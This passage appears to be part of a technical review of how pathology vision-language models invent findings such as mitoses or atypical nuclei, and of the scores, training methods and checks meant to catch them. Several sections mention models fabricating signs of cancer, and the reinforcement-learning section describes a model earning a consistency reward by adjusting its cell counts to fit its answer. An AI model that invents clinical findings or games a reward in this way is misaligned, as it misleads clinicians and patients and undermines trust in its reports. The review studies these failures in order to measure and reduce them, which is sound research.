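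### PathGLS step by step

Image-text alignment does not require a reference report. *PathGLS* (Chen, Meng and Su, March 2026) combines it with two other measures to score pathology descriptions.

**Grounding.** The program cuts the image into patches and extracts the medical terms, or entities, from the description. An encoder pair, one network for images and one for text, turns patches and entities into vectors. Its training makes the vectors of matching images and texts similar. For each entity, the program takes the similarity to the best-matching patch, then averages over all entities:

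$$S_g=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{1\le i\le N}v_i^{\top}t_j,$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of patch $i$, $t_j$ is the vector of entity $j$, and there are $N$ patches and $M$ entities. If "glands" has similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to three patches and "mitoses" has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the best values are 0.7 and 0.5, and $S_g$ is 0.6.

**Logic.** The program pairs statements from the description, typically a feature with the final diagnosis. A second language model estimates the probability that each pair is contradictory. The score uses only the $K$ most contradictory pairs, so that many harmless pairs can't hide a serious conflict:

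$$S_\ell=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{(k)}.$$

With $K=3$ and contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, $S_\ell$ is 0.4.

**Stability.** The VLM describes the image twice more, once after a change to the stain colors and once with a false clinical history in the prompt. The program measures how far each new description differs in meaning from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$S_s=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{stain}}+\Delta_{\text{history}}\right).$$

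The total is $0.4S_g+0.3S_\ell+0.3S_s$. Chen and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations on a separate validation set.

Two of the three parts can miss false signs of cancer. A model that reports atypical nuclei that the slide does not show and then diagnoses carcinoma is consistent, so it can get a high logic score. A model whose output does not depend on the slide will hardly react to a change in stain, which raises its stability score. Detecting an invented feature therefore depends mostly on grounding. The grounding score $S_g$ is an average, so if one entity among ten has a best match of 0.3 instead of 0.8, $S_g$ falls by only 0.05.

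### Results on altered captions

Chen and colleagues altered captions from Quilt-1M, a large collection of pathology images and text, to create visual hallucinations and logical errors.

| Score | Control captions | Visual hallucinations | Logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| RadGraph | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| PathGLS grounding | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
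| PathGLS logic | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The grounding score, one part of PathGLS, fell by 40% on hallucinated captions, while BERTScore fell by 2%. With the published weights, and stability held constant, the total PathGLS score would fall by about 0.15 points. The comparison with BERTScore makes PathGLS look more unusual than it is, because RadGraph fell by 39% even though it never uses the image and was built for radiology.

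Averages also don't show how well a score separates individual false captions from accurate ones. A fall of 0.02 could identify nearly every false caption if scores varied very little, and a fall of 0.31 could be too small if they varied a lot.

The altered captions are a bigger problem because they are unlike real hallucinations, which are ordinary phrases such as "scattered atypical mitoses" that fit many slides. In a published example, the outer layer of the skin became "a shimmering, crystalline shield of violet glass", and thickened skin became towers of obsidian. An encoder trained on pathology text would probably give such phrases a low similarity to any tissue image. A better test could follow *PathoHR* (2025), which creates false texts by changing attributes within realistic pathology descriptions.

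Chen and colleagues also compared PathGLS with an expert-defined hierarchy of clinical errors. The rank correlation was 0.71, versus 0.39 when Gemini 3.0 Pro did the scoring. This suggests that PathGLS tends to give lower scores to more serious errors, but the hierarchy ranks types of error and doesn't include a pathologist's verdict on each claim. Removing the logic part lowered the correlation by 20.1%, removing grounding by 13.6% and removing stability by 5.5%. If those are relative changes, PathGLS without grounding would still reach about 0.61, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on directly matching the text to the image.

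### The best of thousands of patches

Taking the best-matching patch makes sense for a finding such as a metastasis, which may occupy a tiny part of the slide. But it also makes a false claim more likely to match a patch by chance. Suppose the similarity scores between "necrosis" and patches without necrosis are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The best of 100 independent patches would score about 0.50, and the best of 6,000 about 0.60. A 20 mm square of tissue at 20× contains roughly 6,000 patches of the size PathGLS uses. Because neighboring patches resemble each other, the best score rises less than this in practice, but it still rises with the number of patches.

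Chen and colleagues' grounding scores for three VLMs partly fit this pattern.

| Model | Quilt-1M, patches | PathMMU, patches | TCGA, whole slides | REG 2025, whole slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

LLaVA-Med and Quilt-LLaVA scored far higher on whole slides than on small images, although whole slides are harder to describe. Quilt-LLaVA's 0.96 on TCGA exceeds the 0.77 that the control captions received on Quilt-1M. The number of patches can't fully explain these differences, because MedGemma's scores don't follow the pattern and the datasets differ in other ways. Still, comparing grounding scores between small and large images is unreliable.

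A tester can correct for this by scoring the same description against another patient's slide with about the same number of patches. If "necrosis" scores 0.60 on the patient's own slide and 0.59 on the other patient's, the 0.60 is not evidence of necrosis.

### Negation in pathology encoders

To score descriptions of benign tissue, an encoder has to distinguish "no mitoses" from "mitoses". If the program extracts only "mitoses" from "no mitoses", grounding gives a correct statement a low score because the image contains none. Chen and colleagues describe no special treatment for negated terms. Their logical-error group included captions that changed "not standard characteristics" to "standard characteristics", and grounding fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 on that group.

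Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how a pathology encoder handles negation, in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. They had models choose which of two findings a chest X-ray showed, then choose between a statement that a finding was present and one that it was absent. Adding the negation lowered performance by 33.2% for CONCH, a pathology encoder, and by 15.8% for BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical one. CONCH's developers trained it on tissue, so X-rays are not a fair test of how well it recognizes findings, and the result may not carry over to HE slides. The weakness was extreme on everyday photographs, where CLIP, the best-known general encoder, was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negative.

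*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase moves its vector in a fairly consistent direction, but hardly changes how similar the phrase is to images with the object compared with images without it. Training can help somewhat. In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (2025), Vu and Sheshappanavar trained a chest X-ray encoder on opposed pairs such as "effusion" and "no effusion". Its accuracy in retrieving images for negated prompts rose by nearly 15%, while its accuracy for positive prompts fell slightly. The test covered one condition and 70 images.

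*PathLang* varies how a diagnosis is phrased without reversing its meaning, so it doesn't settle the question for tissue. Its results do bear on whether similarity is good evidence at all. On 399 lymph-node slides, the benchmark measured each encoder's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random slide with a metastasis above one without (guessing gives 0.5). PLIP, the encoder family that PathGLS uses, scored 0.565, CONCH scored 0.527, and MUSK, the best of nine encoders, scored 0.624. Some encoders matched images and text closely on average but still failed to separate slides with metastases from those without.

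These figures don't measure how well the encoders recognize a tumor in a single patch, since averaging several patches may have diluted the signal from small metastases. Negation may also have affected the figures, because *PathLang* describes a benign node mostly by listing findings that are absent. An encoder that ignored "no" would treat both the benign and the metastatic descriptions as being about metastases.

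Until someone tests how well the encoder handles negation on tissue images, it is safer to give it only positive phrases. To check a claim of either "mitoses" or "no mitoses", the program can compare the image with "mitoses" and count a low similarity as support for "no mitoses". Each feature needs its own threshold, set on slides that pathologists have labeled.

### REG 2025's combined score

Lee and colleagues ranked the entries in REG 2025 by a mixture of scores:

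$$0.15\,(\text{ROUGE}+\text{BLEU})+0.4\,\text{KEY}+0.3\,\text{EMB}.$$

ROUGE is another word-overlap score. KEY is the number of medical keywords that both reports contain, divided by the number that appear in either. EMB is the similarity between vectors that represent the reports. The organizers included EMB partly because comparing keywords alone can miss a "not".

Almost every team had a high EMB score. In the second phase, the last-placed team, UTWL, scored 0.09 on KEY and 0.82 on EMB, so its reports shared few keywords with the references but still counted as similar. EMB supplied about four fifths of UTWL's total score of 0.31. The winner scored 0.98 on EMB, so in practice the teams' EMB scores covered only a small part of the scale.

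The competition score did separate large errors from small ones. The clearest example is the prostate biopsy mentioned earlier, in which cancer filled 5% of the tissue.

| What the generated report got wrong | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the tumor volume (15%, 50% or 90%) | 0.9749–0.9751 |
| The cancer's grade | about 0.73 |
| It reported no tumor | 0.3866–0.4056 |

Reporting a tumor volume of 90% lowered the score no more than reporting 15%, so the score doesn't reflect how far off an invented number is. A description that missed the cancer altogether still scored about 0.4, because much of the report's standard wording matched. A false report of cancer in benign tissue could presumably gain points in the same way, though Lee and colleagues don't report scores for benign slides separately.

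Models also tended to give more specific diagnoses than the evidence allowed. Pathologists had labeled some breast lesions only as "fibroepithelial", a group that includes harmless fibroadenomas and phyllodes tumors, which are sometimes malignant. The models often chose one or the other. They also gave a definite diagnosis of another type for a lung cancer that the pathologist had described as "favor adenosquamous carcinoma". *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction*, by a team that scored 0.8093 in the second phase, describes a worse case, in which the team's model reported graded invasive breast cancer when the reference diagnosis was cancer still confined to the ducts. A model can therefore average above 0.8 and still report invasion, one of the most important malignant features, where there is none.

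Lee and colleagues support their score with a smaller pilot from 2024, in which the score's rankings agreed well with pathologists' opinions of overall quality. This agreement reasonably supports using the score to rank competition entries, but it doesn't show that the score detects false findings. Lee and colleagues themselves call for measures that check individual facts. The 2026 competition, Grand Challenge's *Pathologist REasoning-Guided REport Generation Challenge*, also tests diagnostic reasoning.

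### Validating a score against pathologists

An automatic score can be trusted to detect false reports of malignant features only after someone has compared it with pathologists' labels for individual claims, including enough false claims to test whether it catches them. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports perfect agreement between its judge and clinicians on hallucination in 30 assessments, but neither the judge nor the clinicians found a hallucination in any of them. A judge that always answered "no hallucination" would have agreed just as well, and kappa is undefined because every rating was the same.

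A sound validation could go as follows:

1. Collect descriptions of benign and malignant slides from several models, and have pathologists label the claims without seeing the automatic score.
2. Add extra descriptions with false malignant features until there are at least 100 such claims. If the score catches 80 of 100, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.
3. Report the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims wrongly flagged, separately for mitoses, nuclear atypia, necrosis and invasion. *AI Consilium* (2026) makes the same argument for medical judges in general, since agreement on one criterion may not extend to another.
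4. Make pairs of descriptions that differ in one plausible claim, such as "no necrosis" and "focal necrosis", and count how often the true version scores higher.
5. Set any threshold on one group of patients and test it on another, preferably from a different hospital.

*CLExEval* (2026) collected 142 model outputs that human experts had marked as failures and measured how often automatic judges approved them. A similar test for pathology would use fluent descriptions known to contain an invented sign of cancer.

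Even a fairly good score needs correcting before its output can serve as an error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a judge flags 80% of the false claims and 4% of the true ones. It will flag 40 false claims and 38 true ones, for an apparent error rate of 7.8% instead of 5%. If $f$ is the share of claims flagged, $a$ the share of false claims flagged and $b$ the share of true claims flagged, the corrected rate is

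$$\frac{f-b}{a-b}=\frac{0.078-0.04}{0.80-0.04}=0.05.$$

The correction works only if $a$ and $b$ are the same for the new model as for the models in the validation. A newer model may make fewer but more plausible errors, which the judge is less likely to catch. Pathologists should therefore label a fresh sample of claims whenever the model changes.

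## Training models to report only what the slide shows

Researchers have tried to stop models from inventing signs of cancer by changing the text the models learn from, the questions they practice on, the answers that training rewards, or what they learn about individual cells. None of the studies below counted invented signs of cancer separately from other errors, so each method's effect on them has to be inferred from other measurements.

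### Removing what an HE slide cannot show

Besides what the pathologist saw on HE, a report may contain the patient's history and the results of special stains and genetic tests. A model trained to reproduce whole reports learns to supply these too. Lucassen and colleagues tested removing this information from the training reports, using 42,433 HE slides and 19,636 reports from Utrecht, all of melanocytic lesions (moles, melanomas and related growths). Language models translated the Dutch reports into English and split the sentences into parts by type of information. The team kept two versions of each report, the full text and a cleaned text describing only how the cells and tissue looked on HE. Cleaning removed about a third of the words.

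In the reader study described earlier, only the model trained on full reports made unverifiable statements, and it made more of them where more of the training text was about something other than HE appearance. In full reports on common moles, such text made up 25.3% of the words, and the model made 1.2 unverifiable statements per report. For other lesions, it made up 43.0% of the words, and the model made 4.9 unverifiable statements per report.

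Lucassen and colleagues conclude that cleaning the text prevents hallucination, which they define to include both statements that the slide contradicts and statements that it can't confirm. Cleaning eliminated only the statements that the slide can't confirm. Factual errors fell slightly, but with 50 cases and one reader, the drop could easily be chance. This is expected, because deleting a sentence about a genetic test doesn't help a model learn whether a nucleus is dividing. Phrases such as "atypical nuclei" stay in the cleaned text, and the model can still learn to write them even when the slide doesn't show them.

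The model trained on cleaned reports left out important information more often than the one trained on full reports (0.6 omissions per report, compared with 0.2). It also did worse at retrieval, which here means finding a slide's report among 1,970 test cases. The correct report had a median rank of 31 when both training and search used full reports, and 61 when both used cleaned ones. But when both models searched the cleaned reports, they did about equally well (median ranks of 63 and 61), so the advantage of full reports seems to come from having more text to match.

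A developer can use both versions of the reports. Lucassen and colleagues first used full reports to train the network that connects images and text, then started both report-writing models from that network. The training text differed only in the final stage, when the models learned to write reports.

### Adding examples of refusal

Moonemans and colleagues instead added conversations in which the assistant declines to answer. They built a training set called HISTAI-Instruct from 24,259 slides in HISTAI, a public archive. They used Google's Gemma 3 to rewrite each report as seven kinds of text, including a structured report, a detailed description and a "negative reasoning" conversation. In these conversations, the user asks for something an HE slide can't show, such as a mutation, and the assistant explains why it can't answer. Translating the text into six more languages brought the total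 to nearly 1.2 million examples.

Gemma 3 also graded the examples. It compared each English version with the source report, checked that the answer kept to microscopic findings and scored its accuracy from 1 to 5. This filter removed only 1.1% of the examples. The data may have been good, or Gemma 3 may have graded its own writing too generously. According to the paper's main text, the team discarded examples that scored 3 or less, but according to the appendix a 3 was enough to pass. The grading instructions allow a 3 for an answer that adds a minor, plausible detail missing from the report. If the appendix is right, small invented details stayed in the training data. Gemma 3 was also not given the slide, so it couldn't remove a finding that the pathologist had seen on a different slide from the same case.

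Moonemans and colleagues attribute ANTONI-α's refusals to give a KRAS mutation status or a survival rate to its negative reasoning data, but they didn't train a version that left out only that data. Their comparisons vary the total number of training samples and include a version with no instruction tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of the refusal examples. ANTONI-α also described HER2 staining, which is no more visible on HE than a mutation is, so it did not learn to refuse every question of this kind.

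Even a perfect record on such questions would be little evidence that a model doesn't invent mitoses. A model can learn to refuse questions about mutations from their wording alone, but it has to use the slide to determine that necrosis is absent. Moonemans and colleagues suggest adding questions about absent features. Reports are an awkward source for these, because necrosis may be present even if the report doesn't mention it. Developers would have to use features explicitly recorded as absent, or ask a pathologist to check the slide.

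ANTONI-α still reported many neoplasms that were not there when the team tested it on 317 cases, 218 with a neoplasm and 99 without. The version trained on 18,000 samples had a recall of 91.28% and a precision of 72.89%. These figures imply that it answered "yes" 273 times, correctly in 199 cases and falsely in 74 of the 99 cases without a neoplasm.

| Model | Neoplasms found, of 218 | False alarms, of 99 | Specificity | F1 |
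|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTONI-α, 2,000 samples | 217 | 99 | 0% | 81.3% |
| ANTONI-α, 9,000 samples | 207 | 85 | 14% | 81.2% |
| ANTONI-α, 18,000 samples | 199 | 74 | 25% | 81.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 150 | 60 | 39% | 70.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53 | 9 | 91% | 37.9% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 218 | 99 | 0% | 81.5% |

The 2,000-sample version of ANTONI-α answered "yes" for all but one case, though the paper presents its F1 as a clear improvement on MedGemma. None of the three ANTONI-α versions beat a model that always answers "yes". More training data reduced false alarms from 99 to 74 but led to 18 more missed neoplasms.

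ANTONI-α gets information from the slide despite its high rate of false alarms. The 18,000-sample version scored 0.91 out of 1 for naming the organ, while the better MedGemma model scored 0.48, and it chose the right diagnosis from a short list in 68% of cases, compared with 45%. Not all of the false alarms are false reports of cancer, but they fit the "positive compliance bias" that the team saw in its answers about mitoses and necrosis.

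### Preferring one answer to another

Both methods so far use ordinary fine-tuning, which shows the model only answers to imitate. Preference optimization shows it a better and a worse answer, and trains it to make the better one relatively more likely. The usual form is direct preference optimization (DPO). It keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference and gives each answer $y$ to question $q$ about slide $x$ a reward:

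$$r(y\mid x,q)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,q)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the frozen copy. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,[r(y_w\mid x,q)-r(y_l\mid x,q)]}\right),$$

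where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. With $\beta=1$, the loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.05 when the preferred answer is ahead by 3.

Both answers are about the same slide, so the model can often reduce this loss without using the image. If "necrosis is present" is the preferred answer in most training examples, the model can reduce the loss by making that answer more likely for every slide.

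Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAGLE*, applied DPO to a pathology model. (These are not the Ding and colleagues who tested GPT-4 on colon biopsies.) They created about 150,000 preference pairs automatically because pathologists' time is expensive. They generated the preferred answers by prompting the model to respond as an expert in pathology. The paper calls these answers "expert-verified", but the expert is the model itself, so they can contain invented features.

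The team produced the rejected answers in two ways. Four image models voted on which patches contained tumor. If there was tumor, the team used the votes to mask the image and asked the model for a poor answer. If there was none, a program replaced medical terms in the preferred answer with other terms from the reference answer, and the model smoothed the wording. The substituted terms came from a correct answer, so training may have penalized some true statements. Neither method deliberately produced rejected descriptions that report malignant features in benign tissue, which is the error that matters most here.

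Average recall on four sets of questions rose from 42.9% after ordinary fine-tuning to 52.9% after two rounds of preference training. A fourth round lowered it. Recall measures how much of the reference answer the model's answer covers, so a false addition does not lower it and a longer answer tends to score higher. Ding and colleagues chose the model's own answers over the reference answers partly because the model's answers contain more explanatory detail, which would also raise recall. Training with carefully constructed rejected answers gained only one point over training with rejected answers made using random noise. GPT-4 scored detailed descriptions from EAGLE and Quilt-LLaVA almost equally, at 58.8 and 58.4.

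None of these scores measures hallucination, though the abstract says EAGLE reduces it. Better evidence comes from the breast biopsy questions that Zhang and colleagues used to test CleanSlide's models. EAGLE answered 55.6% correctly with the image and 42.8% without it. Quilt-LLaVA, which was trained on the same instruction data but had no preference training, scored 42.5% with the image and 43.7% without. This suggests preference training can make a model use the image more, though the two models may differ in other ways and the questions were multiple choice.

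### Pair-DPO: one answer and two slides

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Pair-DPO, compares the same answer on two slides instead of two answers on one slide. It uses the counterfactual pairs described earlier, which share the question, type of cancer and hospital but differ in the finding. Suppose answer $y_A$ is true of slide $x_A$ and answer $y_B$ is true of slide $x_B$. Leaving out the shared question, the loss is

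$$L_{\text{pair}}=\tfrac12\log\left(1+e^{-\beta[r(y_A\mid x_A)-r(y_A\mid x_B)]}\right)+\tfrac12\log\left(1+e^{-\beta[r(y_B\mid x_B)-r(y_B\mid x_A)]}\right).$$

To see why the prior cancels, split the reward into a part that depends only on what the slides share, $c$, and a remainder that depends on the individual slide:

$$r(y\mid x)=\bar r(y,c)+\delta(y,x,c).$$

The first part is identical for both slides, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Suppose the reward for "present" is 1.2 on the slide with necrosis and 1.0 on the slide without it. With $\beta=1$, the difference of 0.2 makes that half of the loss about 0.60, before the factor of ½. If the model learns to answer "present" more often on both slides, both rewards might rise by 1, to 2.2 and 2.0, but the difference and the loss stay the same. The model can reduce the loss only by responding differently to the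 two slides.

However, the model doesn't have to respond to the necrosis itself. Tumors with necrosis also tend to be more aggressive in other ways, so the model could learn to report necrosis whenever a tumor looks high-grade. That would count as using the image, but the model could still report necrosis that isn't there.

Zhang and colleagues compared Pair-DPO with two alternatives. Each run started from the same fine-tuned model and lasted 2,000 steps. One alternative was further ordinary training on the same slides and questions. The other used edited pairs, in which the second image was the same slide with the relevant tissue patches removed. They measured evidence-weighted accuracy (EWA), directional accuracy and paired sensitivity, the scores introduced with CleanSlide.

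| Training | EWA (95% interval) | Directional accuracy | Paired sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.70% (9.91–15.49) | 59.1% | 0.072 |
| More ordinary training | 12.55% (9.70–14.80) | 60.5% | 0.084 |
| Edited-image pairs | 13.94% (10.98–16.91) | 60.7% | 0.090 |
| Pair-DPO, real pairs | 15.29% (12.38–18.21) | 65.5% | 0.108 |

Pair-DPO did best on all three measures, but only its gain in paired sensitivity is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The intervals for EWA overlap a good deal, as do those for directional accuracy.

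The pair loss also accounts for less of the final result than the abstract suggests. The abstract compares PairSlide's EWA of 15.29% with SlideChat's 2.81%, but the starting model already had 12.70%. About 10 points of the 12.5-point gap between SlideChat and PairSlide therefore came from the training data and the rest of the method. SlideChat reached 9.40% after the team retrained it on CleanSlide.

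A directional accuracy of 65.5% means that about a third of the counted answer changes went the wrong way. When the team trained only on pairs in another run, paired sensitivity rose to 0.190, but directional accuracy was 64.8%. The model's answers depended more on the slide, but were no more reliable about which slide had the finding. Some of these errors may come from the mismatch between whole-specimen reports and single slides. When the team repeated the run with edited pairs, paired sensitivity fell to 0.067. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned to spot the missing patches instead of the finding.

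Pair-DPO also works on everyday photographs. The team tested it on eight general-purpose models, using pairs of photographs where the same question has different answers. The main score, group accuracy, is the share of groups in which a model correctly answers both of two questions about both of two images. Pair-DPO raised it by 6 to 14 points over the same models before training. Ordinary training on the same photographs gave most of that gain, and the pair loss added between 0.1 and 4.3 points.

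*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the rival methods. It ranks the two answers on each image, so the prior cancels only over the pair as a whole. Pair-DPO matched or exceeded this method's paired sensitivity on all eight models.

In pathology, the team tested Pair-DPO only on multiple-choice questions, and CleanSlide's slides come from a tumor archive. The formula would also work for sentences, since it needs only the probability of a text. To reduce false alarms, a developer could pair a carcinoma with a healing ulcer from the same hospital and train the model to make "the nuclei are atypical" more likely for the first slide than for the second. A pathologist would have to confirm that the sentence is false for the ulcer, because healing tissue can have enlarged nuclei too.

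### Training the model to see and count cells

Reinforcement learning trains some reasoning models by having them write several responses and favoring those with the highest reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can get it by guessing what is likely without using the image. Three such models in the CleanSlide comparison, including Patho-R1, had an EWA between 0% and 1.33%.

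ASPECT, from the team behind PathoVernier, adds training on the cells themselves. Zhang and colleagues built it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. Before it writes any text, ASPECT generates 14 special tokens that hold visual information. Training shapes them through three tasks:

1. From eight of the tokens, a small network must reconstruct the features that UNI, a pathology image encoder, extracts from the image.
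2. The other six must match the average appearance of the cells, as measured by a program that analyzes individual nuclei. Five of them stand for cell types (tumor, normal epithelium, stroma, lymphocytes and other inflammatory cells), and the sixth stands for all cells together.
3. From those six, another small network must predict how many cells of each type the image contains.

The total loss adds these tasks to the usual one for predicting text:

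$$L=L_{\text{text}}+0.5\,L_{\text{features}}+L_{\text{cells}}+L_{\text{counts}}.$$

The model first learns to answer when given the tokens, then to generate them itself, and finally to write a full response with tokens, cell counts and an answer. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a response earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 if its counts agree with the answer it gives, and loses 0.1 if a program can't read it.

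Results on PathoVernier show how much each stage contributed.

| Model | Correct answers | Counts within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 37% | 7% |
| Trained without the three visual tasks | 64% | 32% |
| Trained with the visual tasks | 70% | 44% |
| With reinforcement learning as well (ASPECT) | 75% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, for comparison | 63% | 30% |

Most of the improvement came from practice on questions about cell counts. Part of that gain came from learning the format, since the untrained model gave a complete set of counts for only 261 of the 759 questions. The three visual tasks added 6 points to answer accuracy and 12 to count accuracy, but their effects don't simply add up. Count accuracy fell to 27% when only the first task was dropped and to 29% when only the second was, both lower than the 32% without any of the three. Repeating the training runs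 would help show whether these differences are consistent.

The reward experiments support checking the counts as well as the answers. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, answer accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, but count accuracy fell from 44% to 43%. Rewarding only agreement between counts and answer raised agreement to 98% but lowered count accuracy to 41%. A model can earn that reward by adjusting its counts to fit whatever answer it gives. The changes in accuracy are small, but they go in the expected direction.

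ASPECT uses the image, since most of its gain in answer accuracy disappeared when the team replaced the images with mismatched ones from the same collection. But even among its correct answers, about half the counts were outside the tolerance. A typical error was counting too many cells overall. In 44 questions, ASPECT chose the right region but the wrong proportion, and its total for that region was typically 1.7 times the true number.

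The training does little to stop the model from reporting mitoses that aren't there. In the one collection that labels mitotic figures, ASPECT groups them with other tumor cells and leaves out dying cells, so the model gets no practice telling mitotic figures from dying cells. Some collections separate tumor cells from normal epithelium, which could help the model avoid calling healthy glands cancer, but PathoVernier has no questions about normal epithelial cells.

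The descriptions in the training data are another weak point. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a sentence about each image's general appearance, including the form of the nuclei. Programs checked the text against the known counts and answers, but no step compared phrases such as "atypical nuclei" with the tissue. ASPECT may have learned some invented features from these sentences, and its evaluation didn't score free descriptions.

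### Learning from corrected drafts

Another way to teach a model about hallucinations is to show it examples with the errors marked. The best test of this used endoscopy, in which a camera films the inside of the digestive tract. In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 1,816 images. Four gastroenterologists then marked and corrected each sentence that contained a hallucination. Only 30% of the descriptions were free of errors.

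The team then fine-tuned four open models in two ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to write the corrected description. In "hallucination-aware" fine-tuning, it learned to label the sentences of GPT-4o's draft as hallucinated or not, and then write the corrected version. To score the results, the team had ChatGPT extract the answers to 12 diagnostic questions from each description and compare them with the experts' version.

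| Description | Answers correct | Word overlap with the experts' version (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA before fine-tuning | 50.9% | 0.26 |
| LLaVA, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o's uncorrected drafts | 86.0% | 0.87 |
| LLaVA, hallucination-aware fine-tuning | 90.9% | 0.89 |

The 8-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning probably comes from an unfair comparison. The hallucination-aware model's wording is so close to that of GPT-4o's drafts that it almost certainly had the drafts to edit during the test, while the other model had to write from scratch. Compared with the drafts, the gain is 4.9 points, which is still useful because errors fell by about a third, from 14.0% to 9.1% of answers.

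An expert who rated 30 descriptions from each LLaVA version saw much less difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning, giving the hallucination-aware version an average of 3.36 out of 5 and the ordinary one 3.24. The score from the 12 questions also combines invented findings with missed ones and other mistakes, so it doesn't show how many invented findings the editing removed.

The approach should be easy to try on HE images, but the editor would need training drafts that contain the errors it should catch. Khanal and colleagues used drafts from only one model, and an editor trained on them may learn to correct that model's typical errors but miss those of other models. To catch false signs of cancer, the editor should be trained on drafts from several models, including many that describe benign tissue. Pathologists would have to mark each invented mitosis or atypical nucleus to correct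 the drafts, which would also provide the direct count that these studies lack.

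## Checking a description before it is used

Someone who can't retrain a model can still check each description before anyone relies on it. The checks differ mainly in what they compare a claim with.

| Check | What it compares the claim with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence list | Features typical of the predicted cancer | A slide classifier and a curated list |
| Other models and tools | Their output for the same slide | Extra model runs |
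| Retrieval | Textbook pages or earlier cases | A searchable library |
| Contrastive decoding | The same model's word probabilities for a degraded image | About twice the computing, and access to the probabilities |
| Probe | A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations | Access to the activations, and labeled images |
| Repeated sampling | Other descriptions of the same slide | Several times the computing |
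| Pathologist's review | The reader's own view of the slide | Expert time |

### PathKGen's evidence lists

An evidence list names the features behind a report, so that a reader can check them one by one. Rajapaksha, Herath and colleagues (2026), in *PathKGen*, take the list from a knowledge graph, a network of 177 nodes that stand for tumor types and microscopic features. The system works in four steps:

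1. A small classifier chooses one of 31 tumor types from the slide's features and the organ it came from.
2. A program looks up that type in the graph and lists the features linked to it.
3. A language model receives the slide's features, the list and an instruction to verify the list visually, and writes the report.
4. A program searches the finished report and colors each feature green if the report calls it present and red if the report calls it absent.

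The colors therefore come from the report's wording. If the model reports necrosis that the image doesn't show, the necrosis node turns green, and a reader could easily mistake the green node for independent evidence. The list doesn't help catch the error either, because every slide with the same predicted type gets the same list.

The main score is WSI-Precision, which a language model assigns by checking the report against claims taken from the reference. PathKGen scored 0.480 on the test slides of WSI-Bench, ahead of two earlier systems, WSI-Agents (0.440) and WSI-LLaVA (0.380). The following results show the effect of changing what PathKGen received along with the slide.

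| Added information | WSI-Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.466 |
| Predicted tumor type only | 0.457 |
| Type, organ and feature list (PathKGen) | 0.480 |
| The same, with the type always correct | 0.483 |
| The same, with a random wrong type | 0.254 |

The added information raised the score by only 0.014, which could be chance, since the 95% interval for PathKGen's score runs from 0.451 to 0.499. Supplying a wrong type nearly halved the score, although the slide was the same. Rajapaksha and colleagues take this as proof that the model uses the information it receives. It also suggests that the model doesn't check that information very well. However, the prompt described the list as 97.52% accurate, so it was reasonable for the model to rely on the list over the slide.

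All 31 types are tumors, so PathKGen would give a benign slide a list of tumor features. The study didn't test benign slides or count invented features. In one published report, a cancer of the uterus was described as not having invaded the muscle, while the reference described minimal invasion. Another report listed vascular invasion, necrosis and calcification as absent, though the reference did not settle whether any of the three was present.

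Rajapaksha and colleagues also argue that hallucinations would have lowered PathKGen's BERTScore, which was 0.908. This argument is weak because hallucinated captions lowered BERTScore by only 2% in the PathGLS experiment.

### Verification by other models and tools

WSI-Agents has several slide models answer the same question, then scores their answers. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *WSI-Agents*, use three checks:

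- **Logic:** a language model splits the answer into claims and judges whether they are compatible and whether the stated evidence supports them.
- **Facts:** a language model looks for conflicts between the claims and a library of pathology texts.
- **Consensus:** a program compares the cancer type in the answer with the verdicts of three slide classifiers.

The consensus score is the share of classifiers whose outputs match the answer, multiplied by the share of classifier pairs whose outputs match each other. If two of the three classifiers match the answer, the score is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.22. If all three do, it is 1.

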